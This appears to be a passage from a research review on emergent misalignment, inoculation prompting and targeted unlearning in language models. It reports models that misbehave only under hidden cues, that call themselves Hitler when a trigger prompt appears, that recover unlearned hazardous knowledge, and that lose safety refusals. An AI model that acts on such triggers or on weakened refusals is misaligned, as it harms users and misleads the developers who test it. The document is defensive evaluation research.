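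| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Mixing one example of good behaviour with every nine of insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o look safe on ordinary questions. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% hardly reduced GPT-4o's misalignment under the coding prompt. The averages also hide large differences between questions. When the researchers offered GPT-4o one wish, misalignment was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell at higher shares.

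Training on good data afterwards worked much better than mixing it in. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful chat examples. After 10,000, misalignment was near zero on ordinary questions and 0.41% under the coding prompt, while the original GPT-4o had none. Insecure code made up over a third of all the training examples, a larger share than in the 20% mixture, yet misalignment under the coding prompt was about 50 times lower. This is probably because the mixture included insecure code until the end of training, whereas the 10,000 chat examples came after it and weakened its effect. In one of the trained models, all the remaining misalignment under the coding prompt came from two of the eight questions, so a test without those two would have missed it.

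Dubiński and colleagues also re-examined the security-course data described earlier. GPT-4.1 models trained on these data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers presented the same questions as teaching material, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect, with a rate of 0.3% under the teaching prompt.

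### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In *inoculation prompting*, developers give harmful training examples an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. They might put "You give reckless financial advice" before each example of reckless advice. This is meant to make the model connect the recklessness with the instruction instead of becoming reckless in general.

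Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* with a mixture of mathematics answers, half in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French. Like the safety constraints in earlier sections, the instruction applied to only some of the training examples, and a label on each example determined which.

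The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Three datasets that normally cause broad misalignment caused much less of it when every example included the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code. Kaczér and colleagues found a smaller benefit from a similar prompt, as described earlier, which suggests that the effect varies a lot between models and datasets.

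Tan and colleagues attribute the effect to how surprising the training answers are. If a model gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.1%, the loss is 6.9. If an instruction raises the probability to 60%, the loss is 0.5, so training changes the parameters less. A similar prompt that did not mention the bad behaviour gave no protection, which supports this explanation.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested the method on cheating in programming tasks, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, sycophancy and toxic replies. The method reduced the bad behaviour in all four settings, mostly without much loss of the skill the data were meant to teach. Instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training usually protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But the effects of wording could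 be hard to foresee. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected against sycophancy much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

### When the instruction becomes a cue

The bad behaviour often returns when the prompt includes the instruction, and sometimes when it includes text that merely resembles it. Tan and colleagues found that "You write insecure code", a prompt that had not appeared in training, still caused broad misalignment in their protected models. Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from such models with prompts as innocuous as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

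In the most striking case, the researchers mixed about 3,000 harmless examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all sharing an unusual formatting instruction. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a test question included that instruction. The researchers then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the prompt, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. With the prompt, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where the method had worked, so the training had made the prompt a stronger cue than the formatting cue it suppressed.

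The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also made models claim to be Hitler again in many cases. An opposite instruction can work as a cue because it shares most of its words with the original, and nothing in training taught the model that "never" matters. The effect varied widely between models. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. When training used a differently worded inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts triggered the behaviour.

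Part of inoculation's apparent success may not depend on what the instruction asks for. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke found that any fixed prompt during training can make the model's learned behaviour depend on that prompt, including behaviour the developer wants. Varying the instruction's wording across examples restored more of both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour. Dependence on a fixed prompt can't be the whole explanation, though, because unrelated instructions protected much less in experiments by Wichers and colleagues.

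### The model's own answers and reasoning

In most of these experiments, the training answers did not come from the model being trained. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which is called *on-policy* training. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set of answers with the same instruction. They discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a", because GPT-4.1 would otherwise have had almost nothing to learn from its own answers.

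When given the exact instruction used in training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to general questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own falsehoods (on-policy data) and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. With on-policy data, instructions similar or opposite to the training instruction no longer caused any misalignment. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so a developer can't count on it.

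Training on written reasoning also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment rate under the exact instruction was 18.4% after ordinary training on Qwen's answers, but 3.1% when Qwen reasoned before answering and the training data included that reasoning. The reasoning text accounts for only part of this drop, because training on the answers Qwen gave after reasoning, with the reasoning itself removed, already lowered the rate to 6.3%. The further drop to 3.1% probably came from the explanations in the reasoning, which gave a harmless reason for each wrong answer, such as that the user wanted one.

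### Putting the instruction on only part of the data

If every training example carries the inoculation prompt, the model is never trained on good behaviour without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Don't Inoculate Everything* with *stratified inoculation*. In their data, 95% of the answers combined something useful, such as historical background, with something harmful, such as dangerous advice. The other 5% were useful and harmless. The researchers put the inoculation prompt on the harmful examples and repeated the harmless ones until they made up a quarter of the training. The harmless examples had various other system prompts, including unrelated statements, requests for careful advice and explicit rejections of the inoculation prompt.

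The next table shows the rate of misaligned answers to 48 general questions, then the average harm score, from 0 to 100, for advice within the training subject. The system prompts used for the harm score contained no request for harmful advice, though some resembled the inoculation prompt.

| Training data | Misaligned: no instruction | Misaligned: instruction on all | Misaligned: instruction on part | Harm score: instruction on all | Harm score: instruction on part |
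|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 76.0% | 28.5% | 12.6% | 79.1 | 28.6 |
| Extreme sports | 33.9% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 62.5 | 31.6 |
| Medical advice | 59.9% | 29.3% | 10.6% | 72.9 | 29.7 |

Repeating the clean examples explains some of the improvement, but the varied prompts still helped when repetition was equal. The financial figures are less certain because the researchers excluded more than 60% of that model's answers, mostly for incoherence.

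The method needs a router to identify the clean examples, and the router's two kinds of error affect the harm score very differently. Averaged over six datasets, the score was 22.4 with perfect labels. It rose to 29.7 when 5% of the supposedly clean examples contained the bad behaviour, even though these were only about 12 examples, repeated to make up 1.2% of the training. At 25% it reached 43.8. Replacing 5% or 25% of the harmful answers under the instruction with clean ones barely changed the score. Developers should therefore put the instruction on any example they are unsure about. The experiment covered only random errors, not systematic ones.

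A user can sometimes still bring out the bad behaviour by typing the English instruction used in training. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced that instruction with a new token, which they taught to represent the bad behaviour and removed before release. When a user typed the English instruction, between 12% and 32% of answers on the paper's main tasks were misaligned after stratified inoculation, compared with at most 8% after training with the new token. However, an automated search with access to the parameters found prompts that brought the behaviour back in two of three models, so it was still present. The method also failed against sycophancy and harassment. Ward and colleagues' gradient routing, which deletes the parameters that learned the bad behaviour, left less of that behaviour but also lost more of the useful behaviour in two of the three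 models.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains the model on each hazardous biology question twice, once with a marker and the real answer, and once with no marker and a refusal. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) ties unsafe examples to a "quarantine" token. According to Africa and Holmes, nearby cues can reactivate that token.

### Do these methods still reduce harm overall?

Dubiński and colleagues accept that the methods they criticise may be worth using, because they often remove misalignment on ordinary prompts and usually lower it on prompts with cues. A rough calculation supports this. In the original experiment, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers to about 20% of ordinary prompts and 65% of prompts that evoked coding. If 5% of prompts evoke coding, its overall rate is 22%, compared with at most 1.5% for the model trained on the mixture with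 20% insecure code. Even if 80% of prompts evoke coding, the mixture gives a much lower rate, 18% compared with 56%.

The method can make a model safer and still increase harm, because the safer model is more likely to be released. A model that gives misaligned answers to a fifth of ordinary questions would fail almost any safety test, so the developer would probably fix or discard it. The mixed model would pass unless the developer tested for cues, and a company could then sell it as a coding assistant, where the cue is present most of the time.

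Inoculation has some support from practice. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and Africa and Holmes note that Anthropic used it to train Claude Opus 4.6. That training was on-policy and included reasoning, both of which weaken the cues. The bad behaviour was cheating on programming tasks, which a model may associate less strongly with malice than the behaviours in Dubiński and colleagues' tests. But MacDiarmid and colleagues evaluated their models without the inoculation prompt, so the reduction doesn't show how the models behave when that prompt, or something like it, is present.

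### What a test of a scoped constraint needs

The router usually selects examples by content, but the model may learn to rely on format, so a test has to vary content and format separately. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse requests for cyberattacks, and the training data consists of chat refusals, programming-course exercises, and customer-service transcripts in a fixed template. The test should present each kind of content below in all three formats.

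| Content | Example | Desired behaviour | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | Write a program that steals passwords | Refuse | The model refuses only in some formats |
| Borderline | Explain how a well-known password thief worked | Explain in general terms | The boundary is in the wrong place |
| Out of scope, similar wording | Write a program that stores passwords safely | Help | The model refuses because of the wording |
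| Out of scope, unrelated | How can I make money quickly? | Give harmless advice | The format brings out bad behaviour |

Standard tests leave out the last row, where GPT-4o's bad behaviour appeared under the coding prompt. The first row matters because good behaviour can also depend on a cue. A model trained on chat refusals may comply when the same request arrives in a customer-service template, much as some models that refuse in chat still carry out the request when they have tools.

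If training added an instruction to some examples, the test should also include ordinary questions under system prompts that resemble that instruction. Dymkiewicz and colleagues did this well. For the instruction "You give reckless financial advice", they tested negations, prompts that share its keywords, prompts about related subjects and prompts with the same sentence structure. The last group, which included "You give thorough financial advice", caused the most harm in all three harmful-advice datasets. Some groups used kinds of prompt that were absent from training, which helps detect a model that has learned to behave well only under the prompts it was trained on.

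The developer should run the same test on the model as it was before fine-tuning and on a copy fine-tuned with the harmful examples replaced by clean ones. Without these controls, it's hard to tell whether a cue triggers behaviour the model learned in fine-tuning or would make any model misbehave.

Evaluators should report results separately for each format, because an average can hide the problem. If a model gives misaligned answers 22% of the time in one of twelve formats and never in the others, the average is under 2%. Detecting rare failures also takes many samples. At a failure rate of 0.41%, it takes about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. The questions should also vary, since the harm may appear on only a few of them.

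A developer knows which datasets went into training and can copy their formats in tests, but may not notice every pattern in them. SURF, a search tool from Murray and colleagues, can look for patterns the developer missed. It builds prompts from combinations of features, such as "contains academic content" or "restricts the answer to yes or no", and a second model scores the responses for a chosen kind of failure. SURF then uses the features that led to the worst responses more often in the next round. When Murray and colleagues reworded the prompts it found, the models still failed at similar rates, so most of these failures didn't depend on exact wording. But the search needs a description of the failure in advance, and finding no failures does not prove that no cue triggers harmful behaviour.

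## What does targeted unlearning show about the edges of a scope?

Targeted unlearning aims to remove one body of knowledge from a trained model, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, while keeping the rest. It combines two constraints with separate scopes. Training pushes the model away from its existing knowledge on the forget set and penalises any change on the retain set. Text outside both sets is unconstrained. Researchers can easily test both sides, because the model should get questions about the forgotten topic wrong and do as well as before on everything else. They can also write questions that fall on the border between the two.

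### A meaningless target for dangerous text

The standard baseline is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which came out in 2024 with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Shilov and colleagues found that 50 steps of retraining undid RMU, so its effect is shallow, but its behaviour at the edge of its scope is still informative.

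RMU changes the model's activations at one layer. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write its loss as

$$L=\alpha_f\,\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\|z-c\,u\|^2+\alpha_r\,\mathbb E_{\text{retain}}\|z-z_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

Here $z$ is the model's activation on a token, $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's activation on the same token, $u$ is a random vector of length 1, $c$ sets the target's length, and the two $\alpha$ are weights. If $u=(0.6,0.8)$ and $c=10$, training pulls the activation on every forget-set token towards $(6,8)$, whether the token is part of a virus's name or the word "the". Later layers receive much the same meaningless signal from all of them. On the retain set, a token whose activation has moved from $(2,1)$ to $(2.5,1)$ adds 0.25 to the loss, before weighting.

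The table shows the scores RMU's developers reported for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, as listed in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024). The last four rows come from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Random guessing would score 25% on every row.

| Questions | Before | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
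| Hazardous computer security | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| All of MMLU | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| College biology | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |

General knowledge scores fell by only one point on average, but scores on ordinary virology fell to chance. The usual retain set is general Wikipedia text, so probably little of it protects subjects close to the forgotten one. Thaker and colleagues add that the benchmark never defines where the edge of the scope should be. Removing dangerous virology may require removing some ordinary virology too, so a test that counts this loss as damage could be impossible to pass.

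### The edge fails in both directions

Thaker and colleagues tested the edge of the unlearned scope by taking MMLU questions and replacing one wrong answer, chosen at random, with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been right. The original model generally did better on the altered questions, presumably because the odd option was easy to rule out. The accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU fell by 28 points, to near chance. A version of RMU with extra adversarial training did worse than chance in every category they tested.

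Dang and colleagues repeated the test on the same model with several unlearning methods. NPO lowers the probability of the model's original answers on the forget set. DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to those answers. The last column shows the effect of a remedy described below.

| Method | Hazardous questions | MMLU | MMLU with the term | MMLU with the term, after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
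| None | 54.4% | 58.4% | 59.8% | – |
| RMU | 28.2% | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 56.6% |
| NPO | 27.2% | 55.8% | 29.4% | 48.0% |
| DPO | 25.9% | 53.5% | 24.9% | 56.0% |

RMU's drop is much smaller here than in the first study. The training settings may explain this, since Dang and colleagues found that a larger $c$ makes the model more fragile.

They compare the forget term to a trigger planted by an attacker. Training teaches the model to produce a meaningless activation when it sees certain tokens, and the tokens then have this effect wherever they appear. A toy model with two parameters shows how the same mistake could also let dangerous questions through. Suppose training shifts a prompt's activation by $w_1$ if the prompt contains the term and by $w_2$ if it asks for something hazardous, and the forget loss is lowest when the total shift is 10. Every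 prompt in the forget set has both features, and no prompt in the retain set has either. Gradient descent from zero therefore raises both parameters equally and stops when each reaches 5.

| Prompt | Desired shift | Shift after training | Shift if the retain set includes harmless text with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, with the term | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hazardous, reworded without the term | 10 | 5 | 10 |
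| Harmless, with the term | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Harmless, without the term | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Including harmless text that contains the term forces $w_1$ to zero, so $w_2$ has to rise to 10, and both errors disappear. A developer can include such text only for the terms they think of.

Unlearning in real models also fails when questions are reworded. Thaker and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model unlearned the Harry Potter books through sentence completions but still accurately answered multiple-choice questions about them. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) tested an RMU model on altered versions of the hazardous biology questions, and at one setting the model scored only 2.2 points below the original. The gap may have been this small partly because the original model did worse on the altered questions.

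Dang and colleagues found stronger evidence that the knowledge remains after unlearning. When they retrained unlearned models only on text about hazardous computer security, the models also recovered hazardous biology knowledge. That text could hardly have taught them biology, so the retraining must have weakened something that was suppressing both subjects.

The proposed remedy, *random noise augmentation*, adds a small random vector to $z_{\text{ref}}$ on the retain set during training, which makes the model less sensitive to small disturbances in its activations. It helped every method in the table but raised accuracy on hazardous questions by at most about three points. With one variant of NPO, a simpler remedy did better: weight decay, which shrinks large parameters, gave 45.4% on the altered questions, compared with 41.9% for noise. Models trained with noise also relearned the hazardous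 material faster.

The paper offers a theoretical guarantee as well, but it is weak. The probability that the noise cancels the effect of a forget term is about

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\eta/\nu}}{1+\rho}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the variance of the disturbance the term causes, $\nu$ is the variance of the added noise, and $\rho$ compares the model's sensitivity with and without the term. If $\eta=\nu$ and $\rho=1$, the probability is 35%, and no amount of noise can raise it above 50%. The measured accuracies are better evidence than the theorem.

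### Prompts that are half in scope

A single prompt can also contain one request inside the scope and one outside it. Thaker and colleagues tested this with TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, some of whom the model should forget. They joined a question about a forgotten author to one about a retained author. A model that had never been trained on the forgotten author made up an answer to the first question and got the second right, which is the ideal result for unlearning.

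The unlearned models usually treated both questions in a prompt the same way. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors replied "I'm not sure I can help with that" to the whole prompt. ECO, which uses a classifier to decide whether to corrupt a prompt before the model reads it, left one pair uncorrupted, and the model answered both questions correctly. More often, models using either method refused both questions. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, was less affected by pairing, but its answers were worse to begin with.

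On WMDP, ECO's classifier had learned to rely on a sentence that the testing software put before every question. The sentence named the subject, and many of the harmless subjects had "college" in their names. Without it, the classifier's accuracy was 37%, worse than random guessing. Thaker and colleagues also trained a classifier on the documents that WMDP supplies for unlearning, and it did no better than chance on the multiple-choice questions. A classifier trained on half of the questions worked well on the other half. A router that has learned to recognise a topic in one format can therefore miss it in another.

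### A detector that sets how much to forget

Requests to forget can keep arriving, for example from users who want their data removed, and each round of unlearning can further damage the model. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes O³, a system that leaves the original model frozen and needs no retain set. It trains one adapter to give refusals or random answers on the forget data. An extra loss keeps the parameter directions used for each new request at right angles to those used for the previous one.

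For each request, O³ also trains a detector on the forget data. The detector measures how far a new input lies from that data at every layer of a smaller language model, then converts the distance into a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. O³ takes the highest weight from all the detectors and computes each adapted layer as

$$h'=Wh+w\,ABh$$

where $h$ is the layer's input, $W$ holds the frozen parameters and $AB$ is the adapter. At $w=0$ the original model answers, and at $w=1$ the adapter has its full effect.

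The published formula for the weight is equivalent to $w=1/(1+e^{-10(1-|p-p'|)})$. Here $p$ is the input's position, from 0 to 1, in the range of distances seen on forget data, and $p'$ is the position of its mirror image on the other side of the centre. For a typical forget input both are 0.5, and the weight is almost 1. For an unrelated input they are 1 and 0, so the weight is 0.5 and the adapter would stay half on for every ordinary question. The code presumably does something else, because a later method applies a threshold of $10^{-80}$ to the same score.

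The table shows Llama 2's accuracy on TOFU after three requests. SOPO, a competing method, trains the whole model and uses retain data.

| Method | Forgotten authors, training questions | Forgotten authors, new questions | Other invented authors | Real authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 17.1% | 14.2% | 19.0% | 0% |
| SOPO | 34.5% | 40.0% | 80.2% | 86.7% |
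| O³ | 15.5% | 19.7% | 84.9% | 88.8% |

O³ removed almost as much of the targeted knowledge as gradient ascent did and preserved nearly everything else. It worked less well on classifying users' requests by intent, where after three rounds the model still correctly classified about 41% of the examples it was meant to forget.

TOFU is an easy test for a router, though. Thaker and colleagues showed that searching for the forgotten authors' names identifies at least 99.7% of the relevant questions. Gao and colleagues also tested O³ on WMDP, but they trained and tested on questions from the same collection, so their good result doesn't show that the detector would recognise the same hazard in an email or a long conversation.

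### What happens when the detector is wrong?

Since the original model never changes, a forget question that the detector misses gets the original answer, so the product rule for task identification nearly holds. Gao and colleagues do not report the detector's miss rate, but their figures allow a rough upper limit. If the model answers missed questions about forgotten authors with its original 90% accuracy, then at most 19.7 / 90, or 22%, of the new questions can have bypassed the adapter completely.

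On the third request, the detector separated forgotten authors from other invented ones with an AUROC of 93.0%. This means that, given a random question about a forgotten author and a random question about another invented author, it would rank the first as closer to the forget data 93 times out of 100. Misspelling the questions to fool the detector lowered the AUROC only to 92.2%. This result is weak evidence of how the detector would handle rewording, which can change every word and keep the meaning.

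False alarms could accumulate because any one detector can turn the adapter on. Ten detectors, each with an independent false-alarm rate of 1%, would wrongly flag 9.6% of ordinary questions. In a test with five unlearning requests, however, accuracy on the other invented authors fell only from 85.7% after the first request to 85.2% after the last.

Gao and colleagues also replaced the graded weight with a switch that fully loads the adapter if an input's distance falls within the range seen on the forget data, and otherwise leaves it off. Accuracy on forgotten science questions rose from 9.3% to 38.0%. This seems to support graded weights, but it is hard to interpret because the questions came from the forget data that defined the range, so the switch should have loaded the adapter for all of them. On the intent task, the two versions differed by only two points.

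Anyone who has the model's files can remove the adapter. The design therefore suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

### Turning the weight into an angle

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation Control Unlearning*, argue that O³'s weight has no clear relation to how much the model forgets. They make the adapter act as a rotation by changing the layer's parameters to $(I+\beta BA)W$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ is the new weight. An extra loss pushes $BA$ towards a form in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. When the entries of $BA$ are small, $I+BA$ is then approximately a rotation, and multiplying $BA$ by $\beta$ multiplies the angle by $\beta$. In two dimensions, for example, setting $\beta=0.5$ reduces an angle of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) to 2.9 degrees.

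The angle $\beta$ measures how far the parameters turn, but forgetting does not increase smoothly with it. On science questions, there was no forgetting when $\beta$ was below about 0.15, a rapid increase between there and 0.45, and little change above that. The researchers therefore set the mapping from detector score to $\beta$ by hand for each dataset. On TOFU, scores up to 0.2 set $\beta$ to zero, and higher scores set it between 0.35 and 0.60. A small change in the score around 0.2 can thus take the model from no forgetting to a lot of it, so the method is closer to a switch than its continuous angle suggests, and detector errors near the threshold still have large effects.

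The results are also less clear than the paper's comparison suggests. Zhang and colleagues report that after the third TOFU request, rotation scored 20.6% on training questions about forgotten authors and O³ scored 30.9%, where lower is better. But Gao and colleagues had reported 15.5% for O³ in their own paper, which would make O³ the better method on those questions. On new questions about the same authors, rotation scored 17.5%, and Gao and colleagues reported 19.7% for O³. Rotation has a stronger case on science questions. Its accuracy on the forgotten training data was 0.5% after four requests, compared with 9.3% in the O³ paper, and the two methods retained about the same amount of other science knowledge.

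### Removing refusals in one subject

A company might want a model to stop refusing cybersecurity questions from its security staff but keep its other refusals. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, tried to do this with unlearning. They used a model's own refusals in one subject as the forget set, so the model never trained on a harmful answer, unlike the models in most work on emergent misalignment.

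They used negative preference optimization (NPO), whose loss for one refusal is $\frac{2}{\beta}\ln(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the refusal's current probability divided by its original probability and $\beta$ is here a constant. Training pushes against the refusal with strength $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. With $\beta=1$, this strength starts at 1 and falls to 0.02 once the refusal is a hundred times less likely. This decline keeps training from wrecking the model.

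The researchers applied this to cybersecurity and, separately, to "safety", a broader group of 637 prompts from public tests of harmful requests. The table gives the 2025 preprint's refusal rates for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The last column shows the rates when the researchers added a retain set of refusals from the other subjects and some harmless instructions.

| Subject | Before | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Safety refusals removed, with retain set |
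|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% |
| Safety | 94.0% | 64.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99.0% | 96.5% | 94.0% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 39.6% | 16.7% | 26.0% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 23.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

The effects of removing cybersecurity refusals stayed mostly within that scope, except that safety refusals fell by 30 points. Removing safety refusals had widespread effects, and cybersecurity refusals fell by about 57 points, as much as the targeted safety refusals. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a similar pattern. Removing its safety refusals reduced its refusal rate from 93% to 13% on cybersecurity and from 100% to 62% on bias.

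"Emergent misalignment" is a loose description of this result. Mushtaq and colleagues measured only how often the models refused, so they have no evidence of the malicious answers to ordinary questions that Betley and colleagues found. The Qwen model also refused fewer harmless prompts (10.5%, down from 51.5%), so it seems to have lost some of its general tendency to refuse.

The researchers tried to predict the spread from the original model's activations. At an early layer, the direction for cybersecurity prompts was most similar to the activations on safety prompts, while the direction for safety overlapped with every other subject. This matches the table, but two interventions are weak support for a prediction method. The safety prompts were also much more varied, which alone could explain the wider spread.

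The retain set restored cybersecurity refusals in Mistral but recovered less than a third of the loss on bias. Unlearning may be part of the cause. When the researchers instead removed the safety refusals by fine-tuning on compliant answers, with the same kind of retain set, Mistral's bias refusals were at 96.0%, and every other subject outside the target was within three points of its original level or above it. General knowledge fell by three points. In Qwen, the same approach left gaps of up to 18 points, and general knowledge fell by nearly nine. The retain sets covered the same subjects as the tests, so a subject that a developer left out could still lose its protection.

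### How much applies to adding a behaviour?

The side effects of forget terms probably carry over to refusal training. DPO taught the model to answer "I don't know" on the forget set, which is much like adding a refusal, and the model's accuracy fell to chance on harmless questions that contained a forget term. The mechanism resembles the one that makes a model refuse to kill a Python process. But the size of the drop doesn't reliably predict the effect in refusal training, because developers often include harmless look-alikes in refusal data, whereas the retain sets in these tests were general text.

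The effect of unlearning has to stop near the edge of a topic, but refusal training benefits when its effect spreads to related requests. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may therefore also refuse reworded versions of them. However, it keeps the underlying knowledge, so a user who finds a wording that gets past the refusal can get a full answer, as happened with translated requests.

The experiments on removing refusals are the closest to ordinary safety training, but they train in the opposite direction. The gradient for adding a refusal is roughly the reverse of the gradient for removing it, so subjects that lose refusals together should also gain them together. Mushtaq and colleagues did not test this, and the symmetry may not hold over a long training run. The O³ results apply mainly when a developer puts a safety behaviour in an adapter and loads it only for some prompts, because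 the model then answers any missed prompt without the safety training.

The behaviour that unlearning pushes a model towards on the forget set can also appear well outside it, even when the developer only wants to remove something. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random target with a direction associated with truthful answers. The model lost hazardous knowledge and became more truthful on unrelated questions. A related method raised one truthfulness score from 39.0% to 43.9% while accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 54.4% to 28.8%, although general knowledge also fell by about four points.
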